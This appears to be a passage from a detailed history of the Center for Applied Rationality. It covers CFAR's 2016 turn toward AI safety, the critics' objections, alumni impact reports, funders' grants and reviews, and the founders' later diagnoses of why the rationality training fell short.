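Some supporters were dismayed by the change. The most thorough objection came from a donor who had attended one of the 2011 camps and expected to stop giving. The donor worried mainly that an organisation committed to one conclusion would come to teach only the reasoning that supports it. If CFAR officially regarded AI risk as the most important cause, and its staff spent nearly all their time with people who agreed, they would be strongly tempted to find and promote only the methods that led others to agree too. Guests would learn good techniques, but only ones that encourage people to work on AI risk.

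This could happen without any dishonesty. Suppose CFAR could write either of two classes. The first teaches people to notice when they are dismissing an argument merely because its conclusion sounds strange, and the second teaches them to notice when an argument seems strong merely because all their friends accept it. Both mistakes are common. But the first class would tend to make guests take AI risk more seriously, while the second might make a room full of people who already worry about AI take it less seriously. Staff who sincerely wanted to prevent a catastrophe could spend years improving the first class and never think of the second.

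The donor added that the people who care most about AI risk may think alike in other ways. Even an honest organisation that mostly meets such people can learn only what they know.

Another concern was that CFAR would have trouble telling whether a new technique had helped, because AI risk has no clear measure of progress. Anyone can check the average temperature to track global warming, and members of a campaign against nuclear weapons can tell they are doing badly if they haven't secured a single warhead in ten years. The donor also saw a danger in success, because if CFAR trained the field's best experts and they came to regard it as a source of wisdom, few of the people qualified to judge its work would be independent enough to say it was failing.

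The donor was happy for CFAR to run some seminars for AI researchers, and objected only to making them its whole mission. If CFAR could run four seminars a quarter and split them evenly between AI researchers and everyone else, the researchers would get two. Specialising completely would give them all four, but CFAR would lose what it would have learned from doctors, lawyers and others. The donor thought this loss would outweigh the gain, so that complete specialisation would make AI more dangerous.

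Other people valued CFAR's distance from MIRI for more personal reasons. A guest who had greatly enjoyed the May 2016 workshop wrote that they had gone partly because CFAR was separate from MIRI, even if that separation was only a pretence, since the two organisations shared staff and offices. The guest fully supported rationality but was very sceptical of much of MIRI's work, and also worried about what friends would think, because AI safety had an image problem in their social circle. A sceptic like this could have tested CFAR's reasoning about AI, but was now less likely to come back.

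A more sympathetic critic accepted that collective reasoning was a bottleneck and argued that this was a reason to stay neutral. At a workshop run by an AI safety organisation, guests would feel more pressure to accept the community's view that AI safety was important, when they should be thinking it through for themselves. Even if CFAR applied no pressure, people would suspect that its general classes had a hidden purpose. The critic proposed that a new group work on reasoning about AI while CFAR kept its name and broader mission. Open Philanthropy had split off from the charity evaluator GiveWell in this way, leaving GiveWell's direction unchanged.

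### Salamon's replies

Salamon answered many of these points in the comments on CFAR's announcement. She said the public workshops would continue, at least for now, and would probably get about as much development time as before, although CFAR would emphasise more targeted programmes. Her reasons were that an independent community of varied people doing varied things improves the art of rationality and helps keep it honest, and that CFAR still needed the workshops' revenue. CFAR was also preparing a training course for instructors and would help others run their own workshops.

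She found the idea of a separate organisation interesting but guessed that there wasn't enough money or staff to run a good one in CFAR's place. Julia Galef was already starting a small spin-off called Convergence, later renamed the Update Project, to arrange double crux conversations between effective altruists and people in technology and academia. It would operate under CFAR but take no position on AI. The critic who had proposed the split welcomed this but thought the project too specialised to answer most of the objections.

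Salamon's original post included a note describing CFAR's aim as "explicitly AI Safety". The same critic said they would be much happier with an organisation that aimed to improve rationality in general and had AI safety as one of its projects, even if it did much the same things in the short term. Salamon agreed that the framing was important and deleted the note. Nine days after the announcement, she published a second post about what people had wanted from cause neutrality. The LessWrong wiki page *CFAR should explicitly focus on AI safety* (2016) described the revised mission as only "partly" focused on AI safety.

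Other supporters defended the change itself. One argued that people who all know that everyone in their group is committed to AI safety can make plans that rely on each other, which is harder in an organisation that presents itself as neutral. Dropping neutrality would also show how seriously CFAR took the problem, and might persuade others to do the same. This is a good argument for holding some workshops only for people committed to AI safety, but it doesn't show that the whole organisation needed to adopt the cause, because CFAR could have created such a group within a single programme.

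The critics had the stronger argument on one important point. If AI safety lacked independent judgement, as CFAR said, then a good training programme should sometimes produce people who conclude that the danger is exaggerated or that MIRI's approach is wrong. An organisation whose donors pay for recruits has a financial reason not to want too many people like that. Because CFAR was now open about its mission, guests could allow for bias in the classes it taught, but not for the classes it never thought to write. Salamon's most useful concession was to keep the public workshops, because they continued to bring in people with other interests.

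CFAR did keep running them until the pandemic. Its public language also remained broader than its announcement. At the end of 2019, its website's slogan was *Developing clear thinking for the sake of humanity's future*, which doesn't mention AI.

### How Salamon judged guests

In 2025 Salamon described how the AI motive had affected her behaviour at the old workshops. She had been constantly frightened of AI risk and felt she was in an emergency. She tried to put this aside and take an interest in the people in front of her, but she was also there to make progress on AI. When deciding which guests deserved the most attention and a second invitation, she mostly looked for two kinds of people.

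The first were those who might do good work on AI safety, because they were strong in mathematics or computer science and thought in ways MIRI would recognise. The second were those who could support the cause in other ways, by giving money to CFAR or an effective altruist organisation, helping to run the alumni community, or spreading its culture. A guest who was good at making things, or who had an approach to research the staff had never seen, might have taught her something, but she says she was too tired to notice or care. She thinks that she and other leaders also passed these standards on to the alumni, and that this made their community narrower.

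This is close to the donor's 2016 prediction that CFAR would stop learning from people unlike its staff. Salamon's account deserves a good deal of weight because she ran the organisation and the story doesn't flatter her. But she was mainly describing her own attitude, and her post also asked for donations to a new CFAR that she said was better. Leah's recollections suggest that guests would have had a different experience with some other instructors. Salamon also says that many guests wanted much the same thing from the workshop as the staff did, since they hoped it would make them more rational and so more effective altruists.

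### The policy since 2025

The revived CFAR no longer designs its workshops to recruit people for AI safety work, win support for better AI policy, or bring about any other result that would be good for AI. Salamon calls the old habit "backchaining", which means working backwards from a goal to the steps that would achieve it. For example, an organisation might decide that AI safety needed fifty more researchers, work out what would persuade a talented computer scientist to become one, and plan its classes accordingly.

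CFAR has also stopped asking people to make sacrifices because doing so will help with AI in the long run. Before 2020, many staff worked more than sixty hours a week, and effective altruists paid the workshop fee more readily because they saw it as a contribution to their cause. Salamon now wants guests and staff to continue only if they can see that taking part benefits them in the near or medium term.

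One reason is that people learn more from acting on their own judgement. If a guest tries a habit because it makes sense to her, and it fails, she learns that she was wrong about something. If she tries it because an instructor said it would somehow help with AI risk, she can't tell whether it worked. Salamon also fears that people who get used to obeying strange instructions for the sake of a distant benefit will be easier for a cult leader to exploit.

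The policy governs how CFAR plans its workshops, but it can't stop participants from becoming AI researchers. CFAR still relies on the rationality community for many of its guests, and a computer scientist who spends four and a half days with them may well hear about AI safety over dinner and change careers. Salamon doesn't object to that. One reason she gives for donating is that the rationalists and the groups around them have a lot of influence on the world and need places to meet.

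Salamon could also reverse this policy. She calls her principles a description of what CFAR is trying to do, not a promise, and plans to review them every three months and announce any changes. Keeping to them will be expensive, because CFAR can no longer offer AI donors what most of them used to pay for. In June 2026, Kingsley advertised the autumn event simply as one of CFAR's "applied rationality workshops".

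Salamon still has her own reasons for caring about AI. In December 2025, she wrote that her motives for running CFAR "do and don't relate to AI safety", said the matter was complicated, and promised a separate post about it. In the fundraiser itself, she said that she thinks the rationality community tends to help AI companies, and that she hopes people who learn to check whether their work is producing results they feel good about will be less inclined to do so.

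## What alumni careers and funders' reviews show

A month after it gave up cause neutrality, CFAR published *Case Studies Highlighting CFAR's Impact on Existential Risk* (CFAR, 2017), an account of what it had already done for AI safety. The report describes how CFAR alumni came to work at three organisations and tells the stories of four other people. Most of these alumni guessed what they would have been doing if they had never encountered CFAR.

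### Case studies of MIRI, FLI and Arbital

Most of MIRI's staff had attended a CFAR workshop. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, estimated that what they gained from CFAR accounted for 5 to 10% of MIRI's research output. MIRI had six research fellows, so this is about 30 to 60% of one fellow's work.

The clearest example of a technique changing a career is Benya Fallenstein's. She had already done research with MIRI while studying in Vienna, and MIRI had discussed hiring her, but she couldn't bring herself to leave her doctorate. Shortly after a workshop in July 2013, she discussed the problem with a CFAR staff member. With goal factoring and other techniques, she worked out why leaving felt so bad, saw that she could fix the drawbacks, and planned a move to MIRI that suited her. Soares thought he would have joined MIRI at least a couple of years later without her. Goal factoring evidently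 helped, though a long talk with a sensible friend might have had the same effect.

Other alumni made more explicit guesses:

| Person | Later work | Own guess about life without CFAR |
|---|---|---|
| Jessica Taylor | Led MIRI's machine learning research | Would probably have joined MIRI later; 10–50% chance of never joining |
| Scott Garrabrant | Researcher at MIRI | Would most likely have joined six months later, but might have taken a university post |
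| Patrick LaVictoire | Research fellow at MIRI | CFAR raised the chance of joining from about 30% to 60% |
| Eric Rogstad | Co-founded Arbital | An ordinary software job, giving away 10% of his income |
| Stephanie Zolayvar | Engineer at Arbital | Probably still a software engineer in Seattle, giving to charity |
| Peter McIntyre | Director of coaching at 80,000 Hours, a careers charity | Would probably have finished medical school |
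| Stefan Schubert | Researcher at the Centre for Effective Altruism | Much the same path one or two years later, or a more traditional academic job |

The MIRI researchers mostly thought CFAR had led them sooner to a job they might have taken anyway. If LaVictoire's figures are right and CFAR did nothing to discourage him, he had an even chance (30 ÷ 60) of joining without it. The people at Arbital, a four-person startup building a website for discussing complex questions, described bigger changes of direction. But CFAR included Arbital for its potential rather than its results so far.

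CFAR's largest claim concerned the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Four of FLI's five founders were alumni, and one of them, Max Tegmark, said that "CFAR was instrumental in the birth of the Future of Life Institute". In January 2015 FLI brought leading AI researchers together with safety researchers in Puerto Rico, and Elon Musk then gave $10 million for safety research. Much of CFAR's influence came through Boston, where workshop alumni had helped build a local rationality community and some shared a house. FLI's founders met there, and the community supplied volunteers.

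Another founder, Victoria Krakovna, guessed that FLI probably wouldn't have existed in the same form without this community. She also thought some of the founders would have started another project to reduce existential risk. In 2013, four of the five had wanted to do more about it, and three of those four had already worked together on a conference in 2011. CFAR may therefore deserve credit for FLI's timing and character without having caused its founders to care about the problem.

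All these guesses come from people CFAR chose because their careers had gone the way it hoped. LaVictoire said he didn't expect to be especially well calibrated on such questions, and there is little reason to expect anyone else to be.

### The 2017 Impact Report

CFAR tried to be more systematic in its Impact Report of December 2017. It had surveyed all its alumni in May 2016 and again in June 2017, asking whether their positive effect on the world had grown because of CFAR, and if so how. CFAR's staff then read each person's answers and decided whether three things were true:

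1. The person's current path was high-impact.
2. It was substantially better than their old path.
3. CFAR had played a significant part in the change.

Anyone who met all three criteria counted as having an "increase in expected impact". The impact only had to be expected, so concrete steps towards future work were enough. Donors qualified if CFAR had led them to give $5,000 more to effective charities, or to plan on giving 5% of their income.

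CFAR found 159 such people among its 894 alumni, or 18%. About half the alumni had answered, so the share among respondents was roughly twice as high. Another quarter of the respondents gave too little detail for the staff to judge, and CFAR counted them as showing no increase.

Of the 159, 15 had worked at or with MIRI and 19 with other AI or effective altruist organisations. Another 28 were preparing for technical careers in AI safety but had no job or track record in it yet, and 27 were doing or preparing for other work in line with effective altruism. Thirty-two were donors, 17 led local groups or events, and eight fitted none of these descriptions. The remaining 13 had worked for CFAR itself or its summer camps. Counting them is a little circular, since their work is valuable only if CFAR's is.

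CFAR also rated the size of each increase from 0.1 to 10. On this scale, participants in special AI programmes gained about 3.3 times as much as participants in mainline workshops. However, CFAR picked people for those programmes partly because they already looked promising, and the summer fellows stayed much longer than workshop guests. The staff put little trust in the ratings, because a charity's founder might matter hundreds of times more than one of its small donors.

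In July 2017, CFAR asked 29 of its most impressive alumni for twenty-minute interviews. Two didn't reply or didn't want a profile, and CFAR dropped five more because it seemed to have had little effect on their paths. Of the remaining 22, twelve worked on AI safety or were preparing to, and ten helped build the effective altruism community.

The interviewers asked each person to describe a "counterfactual you" who had never met CFAR. This helped reduce flattery, because people like to think they would have done something worthwhile anyway, which offset any polite urge to credit CFAR. Many said they had thought harder about their options, such as leaving university early, or had become able to take existential risk seriously without feeling overwhelmed. CFAR's staff judged that 13 of the 22 had gained at least as much expected impact as an effective altruist organisation gets from a new employee.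 The profiles were confidential, so nobody outside CFAR could check this.

### What recruits would have done anyway

Career counts are hard to interpret because they can include people who would have chosen the same work without attending a workshop. Suppose 20 alumni go to work on AI safety. If 15 would have done so anyway, the workshops account for only five.

The 20 is a count, but the 15 is a guess, and a small error in it greatly changes the estimate of the workshops' effect. If the true figure is 18, the workshops added two people, and if it is 12, they added eight. A donor who had paid the old fee of $3,900 for each of the 100 guests would have spent $195,000 per extra recruit in the first case and about $49,000 in the second.

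The Impact Report gives good reason to think that many alumni would have gone into AI safety without CFAR. All 12 profiled alumni in the field knew about it before they came to CFAR, and it was already a major focus for eight. CFAR's staff had recognised most of the 22 profiled alumni as especially promising when they arrived. In the wider survey, 32% of people already involved in effective altruism or the rationality community had an increase in expected impact, compared with 14% of the others. This could mean that CFAR helped committed people more, or that they would eventually have done such work anyway.

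The social circle around CFAR makes the problem worse. Among survey respondents, 29% of those with an increase said they had moved to the San Francisco Bay Area because of CFAR, compared with 7% of the rest. Someone who moves there and makes friends at MIRI will hear about jobs and find it normal to take one. If a workshop led to the move, CFAR deserves some credit, but they might have met the same friends through LessWrong or a conference. Ben Hoffman, a writer in the case studies, attributed about 20% of the changes in his thinking to CFAR directly and another 40% to the surrounding community, which CFAR had partly shaped.

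Credit can also add up to more than 100%. McIntyre's workshop led him to help run an effective altruism conference, where conversations persuaded him to take time off from medical school. If he needed both events, CFAR and the conference's organizers can each truthfully say that he wouldn't have changed course without their event, and a funder who adds up their reports will count him twice.

Success stories also leave out anyone who did less good because of CFAR, as the Impact Report acknowledged. Suppose that in the invented example, the workshop put off two other guests who would have gone into AI safety. Interviews with the 20 who did enter the field would miss those two. Without the workshops, 17 people would have entered, so the real gain is three.

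CFAR could have avoided most of these problems by randomising admissions, as it had in 2012. But to reliably detect a rise from 15% to 20%, it would have needed about 900 people in each group, as many as its total number of alumni in June 2017. Careful guesswork was probably the best it could do for the workshops as a whole, though it could have said more about how wrong its guesses might be.

### Open Philanthropy's three grants

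Open Philanthropy, CFAR's largest known institutional funder, asked for this kind of evidence. In July 2016 it awarded CFAR $1,035,000 over two years, including $720,000 to improve the organisation. Open Philanthropy considered CFAR's management and operations "below the standards that we normally expect from our grantees". It thought CFAR had improved only a little in two years, except perhaps in running the MIRI Summer Fellows Program. It made the grant anyway because it shared CFAR's goals, believed CFAR had already drawn talented people into AI safety, and hoped the money would make CFAR more professional.

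The grant also shows that a recruit's value depends on where the recruit goes. When Open Philanthropy, CFAR's main funder, decided on the grant, it guessed that finding researchers for MIRI might be quite valuable. CFAR's number of recruits didn't change, but after finishing a separate evaluation of MIRI, Open Philanthropy arrived at a "substantially lower estimate" of their value, though it remained unsure.

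Before renewing its grant, Open Philanthropy planned to check whether CFAR had met milestones it had set for itself, including better accounts, regular reports to supporters and published figures on how far alumni had changed their career plans. CFAR published the Impact Report in December 2017, and a month later Open Philanthropy renewed the grant with $1,000,000 over two years. It found that CFAR had "largely met its milestones for organizational improvement" and would now judge CFAR mainly on whether it provided "adequate evidence of its programs resulting in improved career trajectories".

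In February 2020 Open Philanthropy gave CFAR a final $375,000, which it called an "exit grant" and expected to cover about a year of operating costs. It didn't explain why it was ending its support or say whether CFAR had passed the test. The pandemic is an unlikely cause, since CFAR didn't suspend its workshops until later that year. Open Philanthropy may have found the evidence disappointing, or its priorities may have changed. It kept funding the SPARC camp, so it hadn't lost faith in everything connected with CFAR.

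### The Long-Term Future Fund's doubts

The most candid outside review came from Oliver Habryka, who ran LessWrong and helped choose grants for the Long-Term Future Fund, an effective altruist fund. In *April 2019* (2019), the fund's write-up of that grant round, he explained a $150,000 grant to CFAR. He credited the introductory workshops with spreading good habits of argument (such as double crux) through the community, making some people much better at the existential risk work they were already doing, and turning passive members of the community into active ones.

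He was much less sure that this would continue. Most of the people who had built CFAR had left or stepped back, and the remaining staff didn't seem to him very interested in improving the introductory workshops. He thought the early staff had taught truth-seeking mostly through their own example and conversation, while the official classes focused on personal productivity. If so, the workshops could lose the part he valued most even if the classes stayed the same.

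Habryka recommended the money partly because CFAR urgently needed it. CFAR had skipped its 2018 fundraiser while it investigated its handling of a dispute among alumni, and he feared that without the money it would have to lay off many of its staff.

That August the fund recommended another $150,000, which a private donor paid instead. CFAR's application, quoted in the fund's announcement on the EA Forum, contained its most recent career figures. CFAR said that 27% of the people at FLI's 2019 conference in Puerto Rico had attended one of its workshops. It also listed 24 graduates who went on to work on AI safety: 16 at MIRI, three on OpenAI's safety team, two at a research centre in Berkeley, and one each at DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a nonprofit called Ought. CFAR also gave the fund confidential estimates of how much it had influenced each graduate.

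The conference figure shows how well connected CFAR was, but is weak evidence of its influence. Four of FLI's founders were alumni, so many of the people they knew in the field would have been alumni too.

Habryka found CFAR hard to assess because it deliberately avoided being "legible", meaning easy for outsiders to understand and check. He contrasted it with the Against Malaria Foundation, which can show that it has handed out bed nets. He thought CFAR had gone too far, but he saw some sense in its approach, because organisations that chase a simple measure can neglect their real purpose. If CFAR judged itself by the number of career changes it produced, for instance, it might push participants into jobs that didn't suit them.

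In the end he relied on trust, partly because he had made many of his own best strategic decisions at CFAR events. He admitted that this probably wouldn't convince anyone else. He also disclosed that he worked in the same building as CFAR and was technically its employee, because CFAR handled LessWrong's administration. These ties make his criticisms more persuasive and his praise somewhat less so.

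### A survey of people working on the long-term future

Open Philanthropy collected broader evidence between September and November 2020, after it had already decided to stop funding CFAR. It surveyed 217 people, most of whom worked on improving the long-term future or were interested in doing so. CFAR hadn't chosen the respondents, which is a big advantage over its own studies. Respondents first named whatever had most increased their positive impact, then rated 34 specific influences on a scale from "hindered my positive impact a lot" to "helped me a lot".

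In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Rose, who ran the survey with a colleague, put CFAR in a "second tier" along with OpenAI and LessWrong. The top group included 80,000 Hours, university groups and Yudkowsky's writings. CFAR, OpenAI and LessWrong did as well as that group on some measures but worse on others. Respondents also reported negative feelings and harmful effects more often for rationalist organisations and writings than for others, with some exceptions. Rose didn't say publicly whether CFAR was one of the exceptions.

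CFAR's position in the survey is good evidence that it mattered to many people in the field. It also partly reflects MIRI's work, because Open Philanthropy split the credit equally when respondents named a programme that CFAR and MIRI had run together. Like the Impact Report, the survey would have missed anyone whom a workshop drove away entirely, because it reached people who had stayed in or near the field. The field was small enough that CFAR's leaders were among the people who advised Open Philanthropy on the survey's design.

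### How the money followed

Salamon has explained that most of CFAR's donations up to 2020 came from people worried about AI. The table lists the largest known sums for CFAR's general work from 2016, excluding separate grants for the summer camps. The dates and most of the amounts come from the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*.

| Date | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| July 2016 | Open Philanthropy | $1,035,000 over two years |
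| December 2017 – January 2018 | Public fundraiser | $759,829 |
| January 2018 | Open Philanthropy | $1,000,000 over two years |
| April 2019 | Long-Term Future Fund | $150,000 |
| August 2019 | Private donor | $150,000 |
| August and November 2019 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $260,000 |
| December 2019 – January 2020 | Public fundraiser | $225,552 |
| February 2020 | Open Philanthropy (exit grant) | $375,000 |

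CFAR published the Impact Report on the same day as details of its 2017 fundraiser, which beat its target of $740,000. Public donations peaked with that fundraiser and were less than a third as large two years later, though they still exceeded a lower target of $200,000. Career evidence probably helped CFAR raise money in 2017 and 2018, but funders made the 2019 grants more because of their personal confidence in the staff and CFAR's urgent need.

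Since the restart, Salamon has stopped asking for money on these grounds. In *What's going on at CFAR?*, she welcomes donors who benefited from CFAR themselves or want to see this experiment tried. She is wary of effective altruists who hope someone else has already verified that CFAR turns money into good results efficiently.

Salamon's budget for 2026 shows how much CFAR depends on such goodwill. Administration would cost about $72,000 and developing new classes about $25,000. The Bodega Bay venue would cost $285,000 and bring in about $200,000 in rent. Salamon expected four workshops to lose $130,600 in total, assuming that each lost $28,400, as the November 2025 workshop had, and adding the cost of hiring a venue in Texas. The total shortfall was about $313,000. CFAR had $129,000 in hand, so it needed about $184,000 more.

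The fundraiser that followed had a basic target of $125,000 and a higher one of $200,000, and CFAR expected part of the money to come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. If nobody gave, Salamon could still sell the venue, which she thought would pay for a few years of operation. CFAR was still announcing workshops in December 2026, so donations and other income had evidently kept it open. It also seems to have run fewer than the four workshops it planned. If it held only two, it would have avoided about $57,000 of the expected losses.

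## Why the founders thought the training fell short

In *Comment reply* (2022), a LessWrong essay, Anna Salamon argued that CFAR, her own organisation, got less far than people might have hoped towards a "real art of rationality", meaning one that helps people make progress on hard problems such as AI risk. She called the essay personal guesswork and noted that other people from CFAR had other views.

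The essay grew out of an exchange in the site's comments. Salamon had remarked that CFAR ran into the same problem as nearly every self-help and human potential group since the 1960s. A reader called gjm asked what the problem was and offered several guesses. Salamon accepted some of them, added her own, and tried to explain how each had diverted the teaching from its purpose.

### Changing the mind that has to judge the change

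Salamon thinks nobody understands the mind well enough to know what all its parts are for. Several adults have told her that they decided as children never to get angry, because they didn't want to be like an angry parent. They only cut themselves off from their anger. Few adults would make that mistake, but they face harder questions of the same kind, such as whether it is safe to get rid of the flinch away from a painful thought, or to become able to work many more hours. Someone who gets this wrong may not notice, because they have altered the judgement they would need to check the result. A group that reorganises its social life faces the same problem.

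People also had motives that could undermine the training. Guests might want to learn the techniques to look clever, belong to the group or please an instructor. Instructors might want others to admire their techniques, and organisations might prefer recruits whose thinking they could predict. Even someone working alone could go wrong. Many people asked Salamon to help them work more hours and avoid slumps and burnout. She came to see these requests as attempts to keep to their current plans, when boredom or a slump might have been a good reason to change them.

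Salamon thought people drifted, without scheming, towards whatever brought small, quick rewards. She called this "guessing the student's password", meaning that teachers learn what pleases their pupils. The phrase reverses one of Yudkowsky's, about pupils who learn to give the teacher the expected words without understanding them.

### Classes without an outside test

Before CFAR existed, Yudkowsky's essay "Mandatory Secret Identities" proposed as a safeguard that rationality teachers should have some other serious occupation, and that nobody should respect them more for their teaching than for their achievements in that occupation. CFAR had few safeguards of this kind. Salamon says that classes survived if the staff found them convincing, if guests liked them, and if guests seemed to change in ways the staff approved of. The staff followed up with people months or years later, but paid too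 little attention to whether a class had helped anyone solve a problem outside CFAR.

Salamon thinks attention inside CFAR shifted, without anyone deciding that it should, towards improving classes based on what guests enjoyed rather than testing whether the methods worked. For example, an instructor could revise a planning class every month, keeping whatever guests liked, and soon have a polished class that everyone was talking about. A colleague who asked twenty engineers to use the method would have to wait half a year to learn whether their projects finished sooner, and the answer might be disappointing.

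Salamon had originally hoped that guests' own goals would provide the test. But guests wanted to do well in graduate school, speak better in public or get on better with particular people, and the early signs of progress on such goals often come from other people's reactions or one's own feelings. A person can produce those signs by becoming more persuasive. Programming and woodwork provide a stricter test, because a faulty program crashes and a badly cut joint doesn't fit, however confident the maker feels. Salamon may draw this distinction too sharply, since a bad relationship also has consequences eventually, though they can take years to appear and a workshop lasts less than a week.

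AI safety did not work as an outside purpose against which to test the teaching, because nobody could tell soon enough whether a technique had made a catastrophe less likely. Salamon could more quickly see whether a guest was taking up a career in AI safety, admired the staff or seemed likely to defer to MIRI. She makes a partial exception for the programmes that supported MIRI's research, where some techniques gained standing because they had contributed to concrete progress. One was "Focusing for research", a class that helped the programmer Edward Kmett make a small breakthrough on something he had been stuck on.

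### Persuasion in the AI programmes

Salamon's main example is internal double crux (IDC). She developed it partly from how mathematically minded people read a textbook. After accepting that a proof is sound, they keep questioning themselves until they see why the theorem has to be true. She led many people through a 90-minute version on whether AI risk was real, hoping to bring their gut expectations and explicit arguments together. But she featured it prominently in the workshops for computer scientists and the MIRI fellows' programme largely because it often persuaded people to take the risk seriously. Choosing a technique for that reason favours one that helps people talk themselves into things, and she later concluded that IDC often worked that way.

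This puzzled one person who had learned IDC. Their instructors had told them to stay open to either side and to let the less verbal side express itself in its own way, and the class had taught them to listen to that side. They asked whether most people really came away listening less. CFAR seems never to have published anything that would answer the question.

At the workshops for computer scientists, Salamon wanted guests to be able to judge the quality of MIRI's research from how well the staff thought, because MIRI kept some of that research private. But she avoided asking ignorant questions about neural networks, often kept quiet about opinions that might look foolish or that departed from MIRI's, and chose classes partly to make the staff look competent. She told herself that she was giving guests true evidence, but she was choosing what to show them in order to win their trust. It was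 also poor teaching, because guests saw less of how experienced people behave when they are confused.

Salamon agreed with gjm that self-help groups easily become cult-like. Once a group believes that certain people can fix psychological problems, and that anything holding back the cause is probably such a problem, those in charge can put pressure on their subordinates' private thoughts. But she doesn't conclude that CFAR should have been more conventional, because she thinks universities and middle-class culture restrict thought too. She suspects the rationality community of 2008 to 2010 had more of the right spirit than the CFAR of 2018, which had copied ordinary management and public relations.

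### Replies to the 2022 essay

The first commenter thought CFAR "actually got quite far" and worried that people would remember the essay as an account of how CFAR failed. Salamon agreed that it had done some good. She estimated that for at least four days, and to a lesser extent for several months, guests were often more reflective and better able to make choices. Many met people they were glad to know. She guessed that CFAR had also helped effective altruists keep caring about true beliefs as many newcomers joined, though she wasn't sure the effect was positive. She singled out the inner simulator, goal factoring, double crux, resolve cycles and Focusing among the techniques.

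How large the shortfall looks depends on what people expected. One attendee of the May 2012 camp went mainly to meet people and thought at the time that nearly all the benefits came from who attended. For that person, a handful of techniques that seemed real was a pleasant surprise. Salamon, however, was judging CFAR against the hope of an art of rationality that could help with AI.

The same commenter who defended CFAR's record also made the best addition to her theory. The commenter argued that teaching rationality requires fast, reliable feedback, and that CFAR had tied this teaching to AI safety, where such feedback is even scarcer. The San Francisco Bay Area made matters worse, in the commenter's view, because it rewards people for gaining influence and raising money by persuasion. It may be a bad place to develop rationality training even if people there need it most.

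Another reader concluded that the two subjects should never share a camp. Salamon disagreed because she thought that trying to understand what intelligence is does give some feedback, and that it had improved the curriculum. Her examples support her, since the useful feedback came from helping people do research and the misleading feedback came from recruiting them, though both concerned AI.

Unreal, a former member of staff, thought the essay might make the problems look too easy to fix. CFAR was attempting something very ambitious, and there may not have been many people with the right qualities to train. The training might also take ten years to show results, in which case the staff could have mistaken quick progress for real progress and changed their classes for the worse. Unreal also blamed outside forces, such as a consumer economy that benefits when people feel powerless. The point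 about delay is serious, but it also makes the training very hard to prove wrong, because an instructor can always answer a disappointing result by asking for a few more years.

Other readers pointed to things CFAR could have done. One had asked various people there for a theory of change, an explicit account of what stops people from improving and how the classes would remove it, but never got one. Another knew of no sustained attempt to develop tests of rationality, and suggested that colleagues could at least have rated one another on qualities such as open-mindedness. Such ratings partly measure reputation, but they would have made it easier to distinguish real progress from apparent progress.

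Somebody also asked whether CFAR had ever done a pre-mortem on itself. Salamon wished it had. As far as she could remember, the staff had considered running out of money and particular workshops not working, but had hardly applied the method to their long-term goals. This was odd, because they taught a version of it, murphyjitsu, at every workshop, and the exercise would have taken an afternoon.

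Salamon said that a reader who found CFAR too weird and too fond of jargon to bring rationality to the masses had misunderstood its purpose. She said it had always concentrated on fairly small groups who might do a lot of good. But she accepted some blame for the misunderstanding, because she had failed to correct the impression that CFAR would do everything, which brought it more money and praise. In a later reply, she said CFAR had also erred by treating rationality mostly as a skill of individual reasoning, when a large part of it is resisting group pressure.

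### The diagnosis of 2025

When Salamon restarted the workshops, she shifted her criticism from the techniques to how she and many of her colleagues had treated guests. In *What's going on at CFAR?*, she says her standard now is to work hard at influencing someone only if she can work equally hard to hear them and to let them change her in ways she didn't plan. She lists four ways the old workshops fell short of this standard and attributes them to her constant fear about AI.

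The fear most directly explains Salamon's habit of favouring guests who could be useful to AI safety, which the alumni community then copied. She contrasts that community with the readers of Overcoming Bias between 2007 and 2011, who in her opinion engaged with ideas just as deeply without becoming a school of thought.

She also regrets that the staff were trying to do something "to" their guests. This can be a problem even when guests want the same change as the staff, as many did. When a guest arrives expecting to be changed, and the instructor already knows what the change should be, neither has much reason to find out what the guest knows and the instructor doesn't. If the guest then says a technique feels wrong, the instructor may help them overcome the feeling rather than ask what is behind it.

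Salamon's last complaint is that the staff presented themselves as having more authority and charisma than they had earned. She says only that this was deeply related to the other three complaints. Her behaviour at the workshops for computer scientists suggests how they are related, since a person who thinks time is short will want people's trust before she has had time to earn it. But when Salamon discusses money, she also mentions a simpler cause, which is that instructors had positioned themselves as people with knowledge worth paying for. A business coach who had never heard of AI risk would have the same incentive, so a calmer CFAR that still charges thousands of dollars could easily start doing this again.

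Tsvi, a LessWrong commenter who had found CFAR very helpful, made a related criticism under *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops*. Tsvi thought that CFAR had often damaged people's thinking in groups because it didn't treat newcomers as authors of the group's story, and that repeated patches had not addressed the underlying problem. Salamon agreed that patching doesn't work well here. She said this was more or less why the restart took five years and why she called the new workshops pilots.

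### Money, place and neglected basics

*The Craft & The Community* (2017), a long critique of the rationality community, blames the kind of people the community attracted, its concentration in Berkeley and its neglect of the Sequences. The criticism of CFAR is mainly about money. The critic argued that a project in such an expensive city has to produce something it can sell quickly, and will tend to sell an imitation of what it set out to make. To teach applied rationality properly, in the critic's view, CFAR would have had to redesign its curriculum, give up a proven business model, lay off most of its staff and admit failure, and it would probably have gone bankrupt first.

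The critic admitted having little inside information and was recruiting people for a rival community in Manchester. The critic's claim that CFAR had produced hardly any applied rationality is also too harsh, given the techniques on Salamon's list. But the critic's theory about money is consistent with Salamon's about approval, since customers who enjoy a class both praise it and pay for it.

The essay's complaint about Berkeley is also about time. It describes a hypothetical software engineer who moves there to help improve the world, takes a job at Facebook and spends fifteen hours a week driving to work. After work, chores and meals, he has 18 waking hours a week left, and he is exhausted for most of them. Someone in that position could leave a workshop intending to practise what he had learned and never do it, however good the classes were.

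CFAR's four workshops near Prague in 2022 were free and took place outside the Bay Area. If the fee and the location were the main obstacles, these workshops should have been noticeably better. One guest liked the people, the atmosphere and the time set aside for postponed problems, but doubted that there was any special "rationality magic". The guest compared the techniques to a good time-management course combined with group coaching, and thought the effects might have come from the company and the commitment, but one person's opinion can't settle the matter.

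A former staff member blamed the community's ambition. In their view, the rationality project had tried to do better than science before mastering the basics, and often fell short of the standards of a reasonably healthy scientific field. The unpublished trial and the missing surveys of friends fit this explanation well, because both needed only someone to finish the analysis, not a new theory of the mind.

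Leah, the former instructor, had more modest aims than Salamon. She considered a workshop successful if guests became more comfortable with uncertainty, more willing to try things that took little effort or money and had a one-in-ten chance of working, and more able to sit with conflicting desires. Salamon rated how well this described the new workshops at about "5 out of 10". The old workshops may have fallen short by much less under Leah's standard than under Salamon's.

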